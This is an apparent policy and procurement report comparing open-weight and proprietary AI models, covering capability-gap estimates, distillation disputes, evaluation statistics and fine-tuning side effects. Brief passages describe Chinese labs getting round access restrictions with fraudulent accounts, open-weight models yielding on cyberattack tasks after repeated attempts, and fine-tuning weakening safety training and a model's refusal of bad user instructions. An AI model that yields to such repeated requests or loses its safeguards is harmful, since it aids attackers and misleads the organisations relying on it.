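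In an August commentary, CNAS (2026) makes a more direct case for restricting Chinese models. It argues that Chinese developers build their models with smuggled American chips and by distilling American models, which means training on those models' answers. It adds that the Chinese military uses the resulting models and that their popularity with American firms is driving out America's own open-source developers. Government tests have also found weak safeguards in the Chinese models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) replies that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure, and that American rules penalising them would hand leadership in open models to other countries.

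*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how long different groups would take to find a substitute if a lab withheld an AI model. It helps explain why the two sides can agree on many facts and still disagree about policy. Skilled attackers might steal weights or use a foreign model, while defenders, such as volunteers who maintain open-source software, often have fewer options. If members of a group find substitutes at a constant rate λ per year, the share of the group still without one after t years is e<sup>−λt</sup>.

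With Commey's baseline rates of 0.95 for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders, about 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still have no substitute after a year, so publishing the model at the start would have given more new capability to the defenders than the attackers. But it would also have helped casual criminals, who have almost no other way to get a comparable model, and nobody could reverse the decision. Commey assumes these rates for illustration. When he varies them along with the costs and benefits, each of the four policies he compares comes out best in some cases. Under one policy, selected defenders get access before general release, so customers would still get the weights, but later.

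*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes something similar in practice, with developers rigorously assessing each model's risks before deciding how openly to release it. Washington would have more trouble imposing such a system on foreign developers. Cheung and Wang note that the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work if the government applies them at the right points in the supply chain. Cloud companies are an obvious candidate, because a government can regulate a few large hosts more easily than a file with thousands of copies. A customer that uses Kimi through an American host would then be more likely to lose access than one that runs it on its own servers.

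Law-abiding companies would probably obey a ban on using a model even if the government couldn't find every copy. An American bank that depends on a Chinese model should therefore have an American or European one ready, even though the replacement may not be as good.

### An 18-day test

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for 18 full days. An organisation can find out how much it depends on its main model by planning for the same interruption. It should first list everything that uses the model, including suppliers' tools. Calls from its own software will appear in a gateway's logs, but it will need suppliers to disclose which models their tools use.

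It can then block the model for the full 18 days in work where delays do little harm. For a service the public relies on, it need only block the model briefly in live use, then run a substitute on copies of real requests for 18 days while staff compare the results. A bank's list might look like this.

| Work | What stops | Fallback to try | Likely surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint summaries | A backlog builds, and deadlines for replies approach | Staff, or a smaller open-weight model | The people who used to write summaries have moved to other jobs |
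| Programming agents | Unfinished jobs halt and releases slip | Another vendor's model | Instructions written for one model work badly on another |
| Search in internal documents | Answers stop, and sometimes the search itself | A second search index | The bank has to process every document again |
| Review of fraud alerts | Alerts pile up within an hour | Fixed rules, then a downloaded model | The bank has the weights but no free chips |
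| A supplier's contract-review tool | The tool fails or gets worse | A different supplier | Both suppliers rent the same model |

Losing access to a model can break a search index. Many systems find documents by using a model to turn each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Numbers from different vendors' models can't be compared, so a bank that loses its model may have to convert its whole archive again with another.

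The bank should run the test once with only the main model blocked, as in June 2026, and once with everything from the same vendor blocked, as a contractor might have to do after a supply-chain designation. An older Claude model is a sensible fallback in the first test but would be blocked in the second. In a real withdrawal, thousands of other customers would look for a replacement on the same day, so a fallback that worked well in the test might be slow or unavailable. The bank may need to pay for reserved capacity with a second provider or keep some of its own chips free.

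If losing access would only slow programming and leave summaries unread, the bank can reasonably keep renting its main model and store a downloaded one for emergencies. Fraud review needs a substitute that is already running, because downloading and setting up Kimi K3.1 Pro takes far longer than the hour before alerts pile up.

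## Measuring the capability gap between open and proprietary models

A bank that keeps a downloaded model as a backup needs to know how much worse it is than the rented model it would replace. Estimates from 2026 put open-weight models two to ten months behind proprietary ones. Most are sound, but they use different tests, dates and definitions, so a buyer has to know what a figure measures before relying on it.

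### Lag and score gap

Researchers express the gap in time or in points. Lag is the time between a proprietary model reaching a score and an open-weight model reaching it. The score gap is the difference between the best open-weight and the best proprietary score on the same day. For an open-weight model with score S,

lag on day t = t − T(S),

where T(S) is the first day on which customers could use a proprietary model that scored S or higher. A programmer's tracking page, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses this formula with t set to the day of the open-weight model's release.

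Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, worked out both the lag at release and the lag on 3 December 2026. Sebastian Raschka, who writes books on language models, took the scores from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the index as an item response theory estimate. Exam boards use item response theory to compare students who sat different papers. In a common version, a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty b with probability

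1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>),

where a describes how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together, so two models can have comparable scores without having taken exactly the same tests.

Claude Fable 5.2 led on 3 December with a score of 368. The best open-weight model overall and the best American open-weight model compare with it as follows.

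| Model | Score | Score gap | First proprietary model at that level | Lag when weights came out | Lag on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | 31 points | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September | 64 days | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 323 | 45 points | Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 175 days | 177 days |

Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1. Nobody published a better open-weight model in the next 29 days, so T(S) stayed at 1 September while t advanced, and the lag grew to 64 + 29 = 93 days even though Kimi had not got worse. The lag will keep growing by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out.

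The date of a comparison is therefore very important. Suppose a new open-weight leader appeared every 100 days, always 64 days behind on arrival. The lag would climb from 64 days at each launch to 164 days just before the next, with an average of 114 days. Depending on the date they chose, a vendor could truthfully advertise a lag of two months and a critic could complain of more than five.

The score gap stays constant until someone releases a better model, and then it jumps. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a separate measure, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. By yaroslavvb's calculation, it matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But Fable 5 had just come out with a score of 60. A company using GPT-5.4 could have switched to GLM-5.2 without a drop in index score, but it would still have been nine points below the best model available.

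Neither number is a forecast of when customers will be able to download a model as good as Fable 5.2. That wait began when Anthropic released it, and its length cannot be measured until an open-weight model scores 368.

### Estimates from Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into an index of general capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which puts models and benchmarks on a single scale. In May 2026 Epoch reported that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. That gap was slightly wider than the three months and about 7 points it had found in October 2025.

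Epoch compares 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The scores are also uncertain. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 (range 148 to 159) in April 2026, while GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 (range 155 to 166). Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 five months before Kimi K2.6 appeared, so the simple formula gives Kimi K2.6 a lag of at least five months. Four months is therefore only an approximate average, though a reasonable one to quote.

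Epoch AI's more specialised tests show longer lags. Its *Open-weight models* reports that in October GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on a cybersecurity version of the index, with a score that the best proprietary models had reached six to seven months earlier. On a visual reasoning test that uses 60 photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

Britain's AI Security Institute found a slightly shorter lag in cybersecurity in July. In its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 short tasks as the best proprietary models from four months earlier. The institute also had models attack simulated company networks, one of which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. The gap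 had narrowed from the six to ten months the institute measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

However, it says the result doesn't show whether open-weight developers can repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Epoch's October figure suggests that GLM-5.3 had not closed the gap.

### Mozilla's estimate from task lengths

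METR, an American research organisation, estimates how long tasks take a skilled person, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, that length was about 12 hours.

Mozilla fitted trends to METR's results and found that open-weight models reach a given task length 4.4 months after proprietary ones. It reports that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for proprietary ones. During the lag the proprietary frontier keeps improving at its own rate, so the ratio between the two task lengths should be

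2<sup>lag ÷ proprietary doubling time</sup> = 2<sup>4.4 ÷ 5.5</sup> ≈ 1.74.

That is the ratio Mozilla gives. When the best proprietary model can manage 12 hours, the best open-weight model should manage about seven.

The arithmetic is correct if Mozilla has labelled the doubling times correctly. But at those rates, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months and then pull ahead, whereas Epoch saw the gap widen slightly. If Mozilla swapped the labels, the ratio is 2<sup>4.4 ÷ 3.9</sup>, or about 2.2, and the open-weight model would manage only five and a half hours. Mozilla calls its computation a simplified reproduction, so the lag of roughly four months is more useful than the ratio.

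When Epoch AI launched its index, it found that 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's task length. At that rate, an 8-point gap means that proprietary models can handle tasks about three times as long. The relationship may have changed since, but it is a reason not to treat a four-month gap as trivial.

Mozilla also writes that either kind of model "does the job" on tasks under eight hours. That claim is too generous, because a model at its METR limit still fails half the time. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, has described the Mozilla report as partly advocacy. Even so, the report's estimate of the lag agrees well with Epoch's.

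### Benchmarks from three eras

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026), published by the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, argues against drawing one trend line through several years of models. It argues that people design each benchmark to separate the models of their own time, and that the benchmark stops being useful once models improve so much that nearly all of them score well. School arithmetic problems and single programming functions showed how far Llama 2 was behind GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, but they would barely distinguish Kimi from Fable.

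They divided the history into early scaling, reasoning and agentic eras, and chose tests for each. They ran most of the tests themselves, using the software and hardware available when each open-weight model came out. In each era, a leading lab opens a gap with a new method, then others work out the method and close the gap. The time open-weight models take to catch up with the era's first proprietary model has halved from one era to the next.

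This is encouraging for buyers of open-weight models, but it rests on only two halvings across three eras. It also measures progress against the first proprietary model of each era, while that model's developer continues to release better ones. Open-weight developers could match the first model faster each time and still remain four months behind the latest. The gap is also likely to widen suddenly when the next era begins, perhaps in the middle of a buyer's three-year contract.

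### The case for a longer lag in coding

Many companies spend more on AI for programming than for any other work, and general indexes may understate the capability gap there. Nathan Lambert thinks proprietary models have a larger lead in practice, even though his work on the Olmo models gives him a stake in open releases. He writes in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026) that open-weight models are less robust with long inputs, and that users have to restart their agents more often than with Claude or OpenAI's Codex. In a piece on the website PodRocket, he adds that even Google has no clear competitor to those two coding tools.

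A small difference in reliability matters more on long tasks. If an agent has to complete 50 steps in a row and gets each right 99% of the time, it finishes about 61% of tasks. At 98% per step, it finishes about 36%. Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, so the true difference is usually smaller, but a benchmark of short problems could miss it almost entirely.

Test results partly support Lambert. According to Mozilla, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a test of command-line work, compared with 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test made from real software-engineering requests, it scored 81.2, compared with 86.6 for Fable 5. It also took first place in a contest in which developers voted on websites without knowing which model had built them. Most of Mozilla's figures in this comparison come from vendors.

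Open-weight models do worse on unusual coding problems. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* introduces a test of this kind, WeirdML, which gives models strange machine-learning tasks that require careful study of the data. Lambert says it is one of the few tests on which open-weight models are very far behind.

Cloutier and colleagues reply in effect that the difference is now small enough to ignore for much commercial work. They consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic so much money, whereas they say nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for valuable work. Both sides can be right, because a company whose programmers check every change may hardly notice the gap, while one that leaves agents to work overnight probably will.

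### Why the estimates differ

The main estimates do not contradict each other as much as they first seem to.

| Source | What it tests | Lag | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | General ability | About 4 months on average | January to May 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 on long ones | July 2026 |
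| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months | September 2026 |

The choice of tasks explains much of the spread. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions in its current Intelligence Index, and most of the material is English text. A French court that wants summaries of judgments needs almost none of this, so it could find a much larger or smaller gap than the index shows.

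Models also give better answers when they use more computation. Artificial Analysis lets each reasoning model write as much as its developer allows, and its Progress Index charts show the highest-scoring setting, so a customer who chooses a cheaper, quicker setting will not get the performance shown. AISI instead gave every model five attempts at each short task, with at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When it raised the limit to 50 million and used a larger set of tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same proprietary ones, so the limit probably did not distort its result.

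Tuning to public tests makes some models look better than they are. A developer may fail to remove published answers from its training data, or may train on problems very similar to those in a popular test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the team that runs WeirdML, looked for this effect in 17 benchmarks before Kimi K3 came out. For each benchmark, the team set a series of scores and measured how long after a proprietary model an open-weight model reached each one. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the nine benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions.

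The team infers that open-weight developers tune more heavily to public tests. It also suspects that the gap in real work is larger still, but calls this speculation. Private tests can exaggerate the gap too. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and a host's faulty software can make a good model perform badly. OpenAI had access to some questions from one private mathematics test, which may have raised its scores. The true gap on unfamiliar tasks is therefore probably larger than public tests show, but it may be less than eight to ten months.

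Lambert also presumes that Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks because they want to appear close behind the American labs. He calls it naive to attribute their success to this focus, since the models perform well in actual use.

### Unreleased models and restricted requests

All these lags compare open-weight models with proprietary models that customers can use. Raschka warns that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but offered it only to selected organisations, and the public got access to Fable 5 on 9 June. If Mythos Preview would already have scored 323, Ergo was 240 days behind the best existing model on 3 December, rather than 177 days behind the best one on general sale.

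For an ordinary purchase, such as a bank's, the right comparison is with the best publicly available models, since the bank can't buy access to unreleased ones. A defence ministry has more reason to care about unreleased models, because a rival or an ally may already be using one. Open-weight developers have unreleased models too, since they have to finish training a model before they can publish it.

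Even a generally available model may not give every customer its full ability. Anthropic and OpenAI block some requests about cyberattacks and other dangerous topics, and Fable 5 may pass such a request to a weaker model. Mozilla notes that the scores for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are for the complete systems, including these fallbacks. Artificial Analysis says that blocked questions have no material effect on its results, but an average can hide a serious problem for one department.

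A bank's security team might want a model to show how an intruder could exploit a flaw in its payment software. Fable 5 might refuse or pass the request to the weaker model, while GLM-5.3 would probably help. AISI's testers met little resistance from open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but usually answered after a few more attempts. The open-weight model might therefore be the better tool for this team, although CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber work than the strongest proprietary models. If Anthropic approved the bank for Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, that proprietary model would probably be the better choice.

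### Distillation

Open-weight developers can catch up faster through distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of stronger ones. Their models gain some of the stronger models' skill without the developers having to work out how to create it. Developers can also have a stronger model grade their model's attempts, and reward the better ones.

Distillation is common and often legitimate. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the leading labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes it as a cheap way to transfer ability from a large model to a small one. CNAS (2026) notes that OpenAI offers business customers tools for doing this. The dispute is about companies that copy a competitor's model without permission.

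Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to access Claude. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and write out the reasoning behind them, while Moonshot targeted its skill at programming and using tools. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation, telling a committee of Congress that DeepSeek employees had found ways round OpenAI's access restrictions.

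Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. The post describes this evidence but does not include the records, so outsiders can't check it. The accusation that the companies used Claude at scale is still specific and plausible. Anthropic's further claim, that the Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on American models, is harder to establish.

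In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they restrict AI models. Anthropic's figures provide rough evidence. By its count, MiniMax collected almost four times as many exchanges as Moonshot, yet Moonshot has the leading open-weight model. This suggests that the number of copied answers isn't decisive, though Moonshot may have chosen better prompts or avoided detection more often.

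Lambert thinks the emphasis on distillation obscures another source of progress. Developers now train models in artificial environments, such as a simulated office program in which software can check whether the model completed its task. American labs pay data companies large sums for new environments, and Chinese labs buy them later at a steep discount, a trade that would continue even if distillation stopped.

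Other people found the complaint hypocritical. The headline of *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) includes the mocking phrase "How the turn tables", and publishers such as the New York Times have sued AI labs for training on their work without permission. This may weaken the labs' moral position, but it doesn't change how much the copying helped the Chinese companies.

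The labs are trying to make distillation harder. Anthropic looks for large numbers of similar prompts from coordinated accounts, and is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that technology could help solve the problem (Semafor, *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*, 2026). The labs are unlikely to stop distillation completely while they sell access to millions of customers. Toner (2026) testified to the Senate that AI companies have had mixed success against misuse in general, and have to balance prevention against easy access.

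### Whether the gap will last

Distillation needs a better model to copy, so a developer that relied on it entirely could come very close to the frontier but not pass it. If proprietary labs blocked most copying, the lag would probably lengthen, but not without limit, because open-weight developers also have their own researchers, data and chips. Lambert (2026), in *Interconnects*, quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis as saying that Moonshot's staff are probably as skilled as those at the American labs but have far less computing power.

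The gap shows no steady trend across past releases. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 arrived 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind in 2025, and, in 2026, Kimi K3 95 days behind and K3.1 Pro 64 days behind. *How far behind are open models* found on private tests that the gap grew after DeepSeek-R1, while AISI found that it shrank in cybersecurity. American open-weight models have narrowed the gap more clearly. Lambert says that they used to trail by eight or nine months, and that Ergo is the first whose lag is within the usual range for Chinese models.

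Buyers should therefore plan for a lag of several months that shortens or lengthens with each release. Lambert expects open-weight models to struggle most in specialised fields such as law, accounting and healthcare, where good training data is private. Many large organisations want to use AI in these fields.

The lag could shrink even while proprietary labs pulled further ahead. If the labs kept their strongest models for internal use, the public frontier would advance more slowly and open-weight models would seem to catch up, but nobody outside the labs could copy or buy those stronger models.

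### What "parity" could mean

By 3 December 2026, open-weight models had matched a recent frontier model but not the best proprietary model on sale. Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with Fable 5.1, from September, and 31 points behind Fable 5.2. A company that was satisfied with Fable 5.1 in the autumn has good reason to try Kimi now.

Open-weight models have also matched proprietary models on some kinds of work, such as building websites, but not on professional knowledge work. Mozilla reports that Fable 5 led Kimi K3 there by 92 Elo rating points, which means that judges would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. The gap can be much wider with very long documents. In a test of finding several facts in a text of a million tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%.

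The model a buyer can run may be weaker than the open-weight leader. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the overall leader, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. A small agency with one server should compare the model that fits on it, not Kimi K3.1 Pro, with whatever it now rents.

Parity with the labs' unreleased models is very unlikely, though outsiders can't measure it.

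Many organisations need only a model that is good enough for the job, even if it trails the best proprietary models. One programmer who commented on *How far behind are open models* has access to Opus 4.6 but sometimes chooses a small Qwen model, because it does the boring work while he still has to keep up with the code. Similarly, if a model sorts an agency's letters accurately enough, another model's 31-point lead on a general index may not matter to the agency. Only a test on the agency's own letters can show whether the model is accurate enough.

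## Testing and training a model on the organisation's own work

An agency can't learn from a leaderboard whether a model will sort its letters accurately enough, even if the leaderboard covers the right field. Chen and colleagues ran seven large models, two of them their own, on several public legal tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on LegalBench, a collection of 162 legal-reasoning tasks, with 84.3%. It came last, with 55.5%, on the Legal Agent Benchmark from Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms. A firm's decision to buy the model could therefore have depended on which test it read about.

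Public scores are still useful for drawing up a shortlist. After that, the organisation needs to test the models on its own work, and it may also benefit from training a model on that work.

### Building the test

The agency should start by drawing several hundred letters at random from the past year, because staff who choose examples from memory tend to pick the strange ones. A random sample may contain very few letters with serious consequences, such as appeals close to a deadline, so the agency should collect extra letters like these and report their results separately.

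Experts then decide the right answers. Two caseworkers can label each letter independently, and a third can settle disagreements. If the first two agree on only 90% of the letters, the agency has little basis for demanding 95% accuracy from a model.

Longer work needs a marking scheme. For legal research reports, Chen and colleagues had experienced lawyers list the points that a good answer must include and others that would be helpful. They score completeness as

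(R + H) / (N + H),

where N is the number of required points, R is the credit for those the report covers, and H is the credit for helpful ones. A partly covered point earns half a mark. A report that covers six of eight required points and two helpful ones scores (6 + 2) / (8 + 2), or 80%. An AI model did the marking, and the team calibrated its scores against experts' judgements. An organisation that copies this method should check the AI marker in the same way, preferably using one from a different developer than the models on trial, since an AI marker may favour answers from its own family.

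The agency should hide perhaps half the tasks from the people who write prompts or train models. They will adjust their work until it does well on the examples they can see, so only the hidden half gives a fair estimate of how the model will do on next month's letters. The agency should also keep the test in its own files, because a vendor can shut down a hosted testing service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists a scheduled shutdown date of 30 November 2026 for Evals, the company's hosted testing service.

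Each model should get the same instructions, documents, tools and limits on time and spending. Otherwise, a model may score higher because it had a better search engine. Chen and colleagues ran every model in the same software, though they could not rule out hidden additions to the proprietary services. They also ran a blind comparison of complete systems, in which the Thomson system searched licensed legal and news databases while models from OpenAI and Anthropic searched the web. Experts preferred the Thomson system overall, most clearly on legal questions. This result can help a customer choose a finished product, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the model.

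### Counting serious errors separately

Accuracy treats all mistakes alike. Suppose two models each sort the same 1,000 letters, with these results.

| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 800 | 840 |
| Wrong team, which forwards the letter the same day | 190 | 130 |
| Reply goes out late | 9 | 18 |
| Claimant misses an appeal deadline or loses a payment | 1 | 12 |

Model B is more accurate, but most agencies would prefer Model A. The agency should define these categories before it sees any results, so that nobody can adjust them to favour a model.

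Measuring a low error rate takes a large sample. If a model makes no serious errors on n independent tasks, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 200 faultless letters, that upper limit is 1.5%, or 1,500 serious errors a year in an agency that handles 100,000 letters. A small test can therefore rule out a bad model but can't show that a model is safe to leave unsupervised.

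### How many tasks are enough

Suppose the agency tests its current model on 200 letters and a new one on 200 others, and they score 80% and 84%. The standard error measures how much the difference between the scores would typically vary by chance. For scores p₁ and p₂ on n tasks each, it is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n) = √(0.16/200 + 0.1344/200) ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 points. The four-point gap is therefore about one standard error. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time.

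A better test would have an 80% chance of detecting a true four-point difference (its power) and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference between equally good models. These choices contribute the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 to the formula for the number of tasks per model:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.16 + 0.1344) / 0.04² ≈ 1,440.

If the samples are independent, the agency needs about 2,880 letters in all. Larger differences take far fewer letters to detect, and about 200 per model are enough to distinguish 80% from 90%.

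The agency can save a lot of work by giving both models the same letters, because neither model can then get an easier sample by luck. Suppose only the new model is right on 8% of letters, only the old one is right on 4%, and they are both right or both wrong on the rest. The variance in the formula falls from 0.2944 to 0.12 − 0.04² = 0.1184, and the agency needs about 580 letters. The saving is larger the more often the models succeed and fail on the same letters, which they usually do to some extent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction in variance, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that the method can reveal differences several times smaller.

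Models also give different answers to the same question on different runs. In Miller's example with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. But repetition can't make up for a narrow choice of questions. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the simple estimate, because a model that misunderstands a passage gets several questions wrong. Ten letters to the agency from one claimant should therefore not count as ten independent tasks.

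When an agency compares many models, one of them may lead by luck. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the published scores of nine models on a 14,042-question test. After a correction for the 36 possible pairings, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. The individual answers were not public, so the method was conservative, and a paired analysis might have confirmed more of the gaps. An agency that has the individual answers can do the paired analysis itself.

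An agency that hopes to switch to a cheaper model needs evidence that the model is not much worse, and a test too small to find a difference doesn't provide it. The agency should decide in advance how much accuracy it would give up, perhaps two points, and switch only if the results show that a larger loss is unlikely. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets such limits beforehand and also compares two samples from the same model. This comparison is worth copying because any difference it finds must come from chance or a fault in the test.

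### Bridgewater's six tasks

Bridgewater, the world's largest hedge fund, ran an in-house comparison of this kind and then trained a model that beat the ones it could rent. Its staff describe the work in *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, published in June 2026 by Thinking Machines Lab, which sells the training service they used.

The six tasks come from investors' daily reading. The model has to decide whether a news article matters to a senior investor, whether a central bank document signals the direction of interest rates, and whether a research document helps to answer a question. It also has to tell routine research documents from those with new analysis and find where that analysis ends. The last two tasks are to find where the boilerplate begins in a document and in an email.

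Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged about 50% accuracy with prompts that only stated each task. Bridgewater's experts then wrote detailed instructions and changed some of the tasks. For instance, they had the models sort news into relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant, because a small company's stock market listing is financial news but of little use to an investor who studies whole economies. Accuracy rose to the mid-70s. Automatic methods for improving prompts did not raise it further, and no model reached the 80% investors wanted before trusting it.

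Bridgewater next fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The tuned model averaged 84.7%, compared with 78.2% for the best proprietary model, which Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies as GPT-5.5. The tuned model made about 30% fewer mistakes and cost about one fourteenth as much to run per task.

Bridgewater first bought the labels from vendors whose staff were not financial experts, and many of the labels were wrong. It trained a model on them and then had the model answer the same examples. Where the model's answer still differed from the label, the example was probably difficult or wrongly labelled, so Bridgewater sent it to its own experts. This let the experts correct the training data without reading all of it. Bridgewater used separate test data for the final scores.

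The paper gives neither the number of test documents nor any error bars. By the formula above, detecting a true difference between 78.2% and 84.7% would take about 560 documents per model in independent samples, or fewer if both models were tested on the same documents. Bridgewater may well have had enough, but readers can't check. The Decoder also points out that both companies have an interest in the result.

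Six tasks at one firm can show that such a gain is possible, but not how often other organisations should expect one. The tasks were short, repetitive decisions that experts could make easily but found hard to explain. Sorting an agency's letters may be similar, but drafting a merger agreement is very different. Bridgewater says its other internal tasks show the same pattern, but it chose the six from data it could release. The running cost excludes the experts' time and the experiments.

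The result also depends on which rival models are tested. *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) tested a small fine-tuned Qwen model on detecting anxiety in social media posts. The model scored 0.812, just above GPT-5.6 Luna at 0.806 but below Claude Sonnet 5 at 0.846. If GPT-5.6 Luna had been the only proprietary model tested, the paper could have concluded that fine-tuning wins.

### How fine-tuning works

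The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, adjusts the model's weights to make an expert's answer to a task more likely. Preference training uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and a program or another model scores them.

Bridgewater used reinforcement learning. Its final method gives each answer the score

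r = reward − β × average(log p<sub>student</sub> − log p<sub>teacher</sub>),

where the reward depends on whether the answer is right. The student is the model in training, the teacher is an earlier version of it, and p is the probability that each gives to the next piece of text. The second term penalises the student for moving away from the teacher, and β sets the size of the penalty. Training then compares each score with the average and makes the better answers more likely. Every 20 steps, the student becomes the new teacher, but only if it has just set a record on a separate set of examples.

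These details made a large difference. The untuned Qwen model averaged 44.8%, and a standard training method raised it to 73.5%, still below the best proprietary model with expert prompts. Bridgewater's model overtook the proprietary one only after several rounds of experiments. A company that hires a contractor to run a standard method once could easily end up with a worse model than one it could rent.

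Good prompts produced most of the improvement the proprietary models needed, so an organisation should try prompting first. It should also try letting the model search the organisation's documents. Search suits facts that change, such as this year's benefit rates, because staff can update a document without retraining the model. Fine-tuning is more promising for judgements that experts make consistently but can't write down.

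### Damage to other skills

Training a model for one skill can damage others, because many skills depend on the same weights. Researchers call this forgetting. A test of the new task won't reveal it, and general benchmarks may not either.

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, fine-tuned seven open-weight models on legal and medical material. After legal training, a Qwen model with 80 billion weights did slightly better on standard tests of knowledge and instruction-following, but its score for working reliably in several languages fell by 16.4%. A Swiss court that checked only the standard scores might not discover this drop until it used the model on a document in Italian.

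In a controlled comparison, supervised fine-tuning reduced general abilities the most, by an average of 12.7%, while preference training reduced them by less than 3%. After supervised training on legal data, Gemma models attempted far fewer tasks whose instructions were incomplete, and Llama models wrote much shorter answers. Some of these changes might suit a particular customer, but the customer should know about them. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training.

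Two common precautions reduce the damage but also the benefit. One is to train only a small set of additional weights, a method called LoRA. The other is to merge the tuned model with the original by averaging their weights:

merged weights = α × tuned weights + (1 − α) × original weights.

A lower α preserves more of the original model's skills but less of what the model has learned since. Thede and colleagues found no setting that avoided this trade-off.

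Chen and colleagues, who work with some of the same people at Thomson Reuters, found a better compromise for their much larger project. They trained a Qwen model on 200 billion tokens of legal, news and general text, then merged it with its earlier version. Training heavily and keeping relatively little of the change in the merge worked better than training lightly. They then used preference training and reinforcement learning, but avoided a separate supervised stage because it causes forgetting.

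The resulting model, Thomson, improved from 70.6% to 85.7% on Harvey's agent benchmark, close to Claude Opus 4.8 at 86.9%. Its coding score fell from 43.9% to 39.9%. The paper calls coding the only domain with mild forgetting, but Thomson's robustness score also fell, from 66.7% to 60.3%. That score combines two tests. Thomson improved on the first, which checks whether the model notices that a legal question lacks essential facts. The second checks whether the model refuses to rely on an overruled precedent when a user tells it to. If the robustness score is a simple average, Thomson's result on the second test fell from about 81% to 63%, which is a bigger concern for a law firm than the drop in coding.

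An organisation should therefore run two tests both before and after fine-tuning a model. One should cover the target task and the other everything else staff will use the model for, including unclear requests, requests in other languages and instructions it should refuse.

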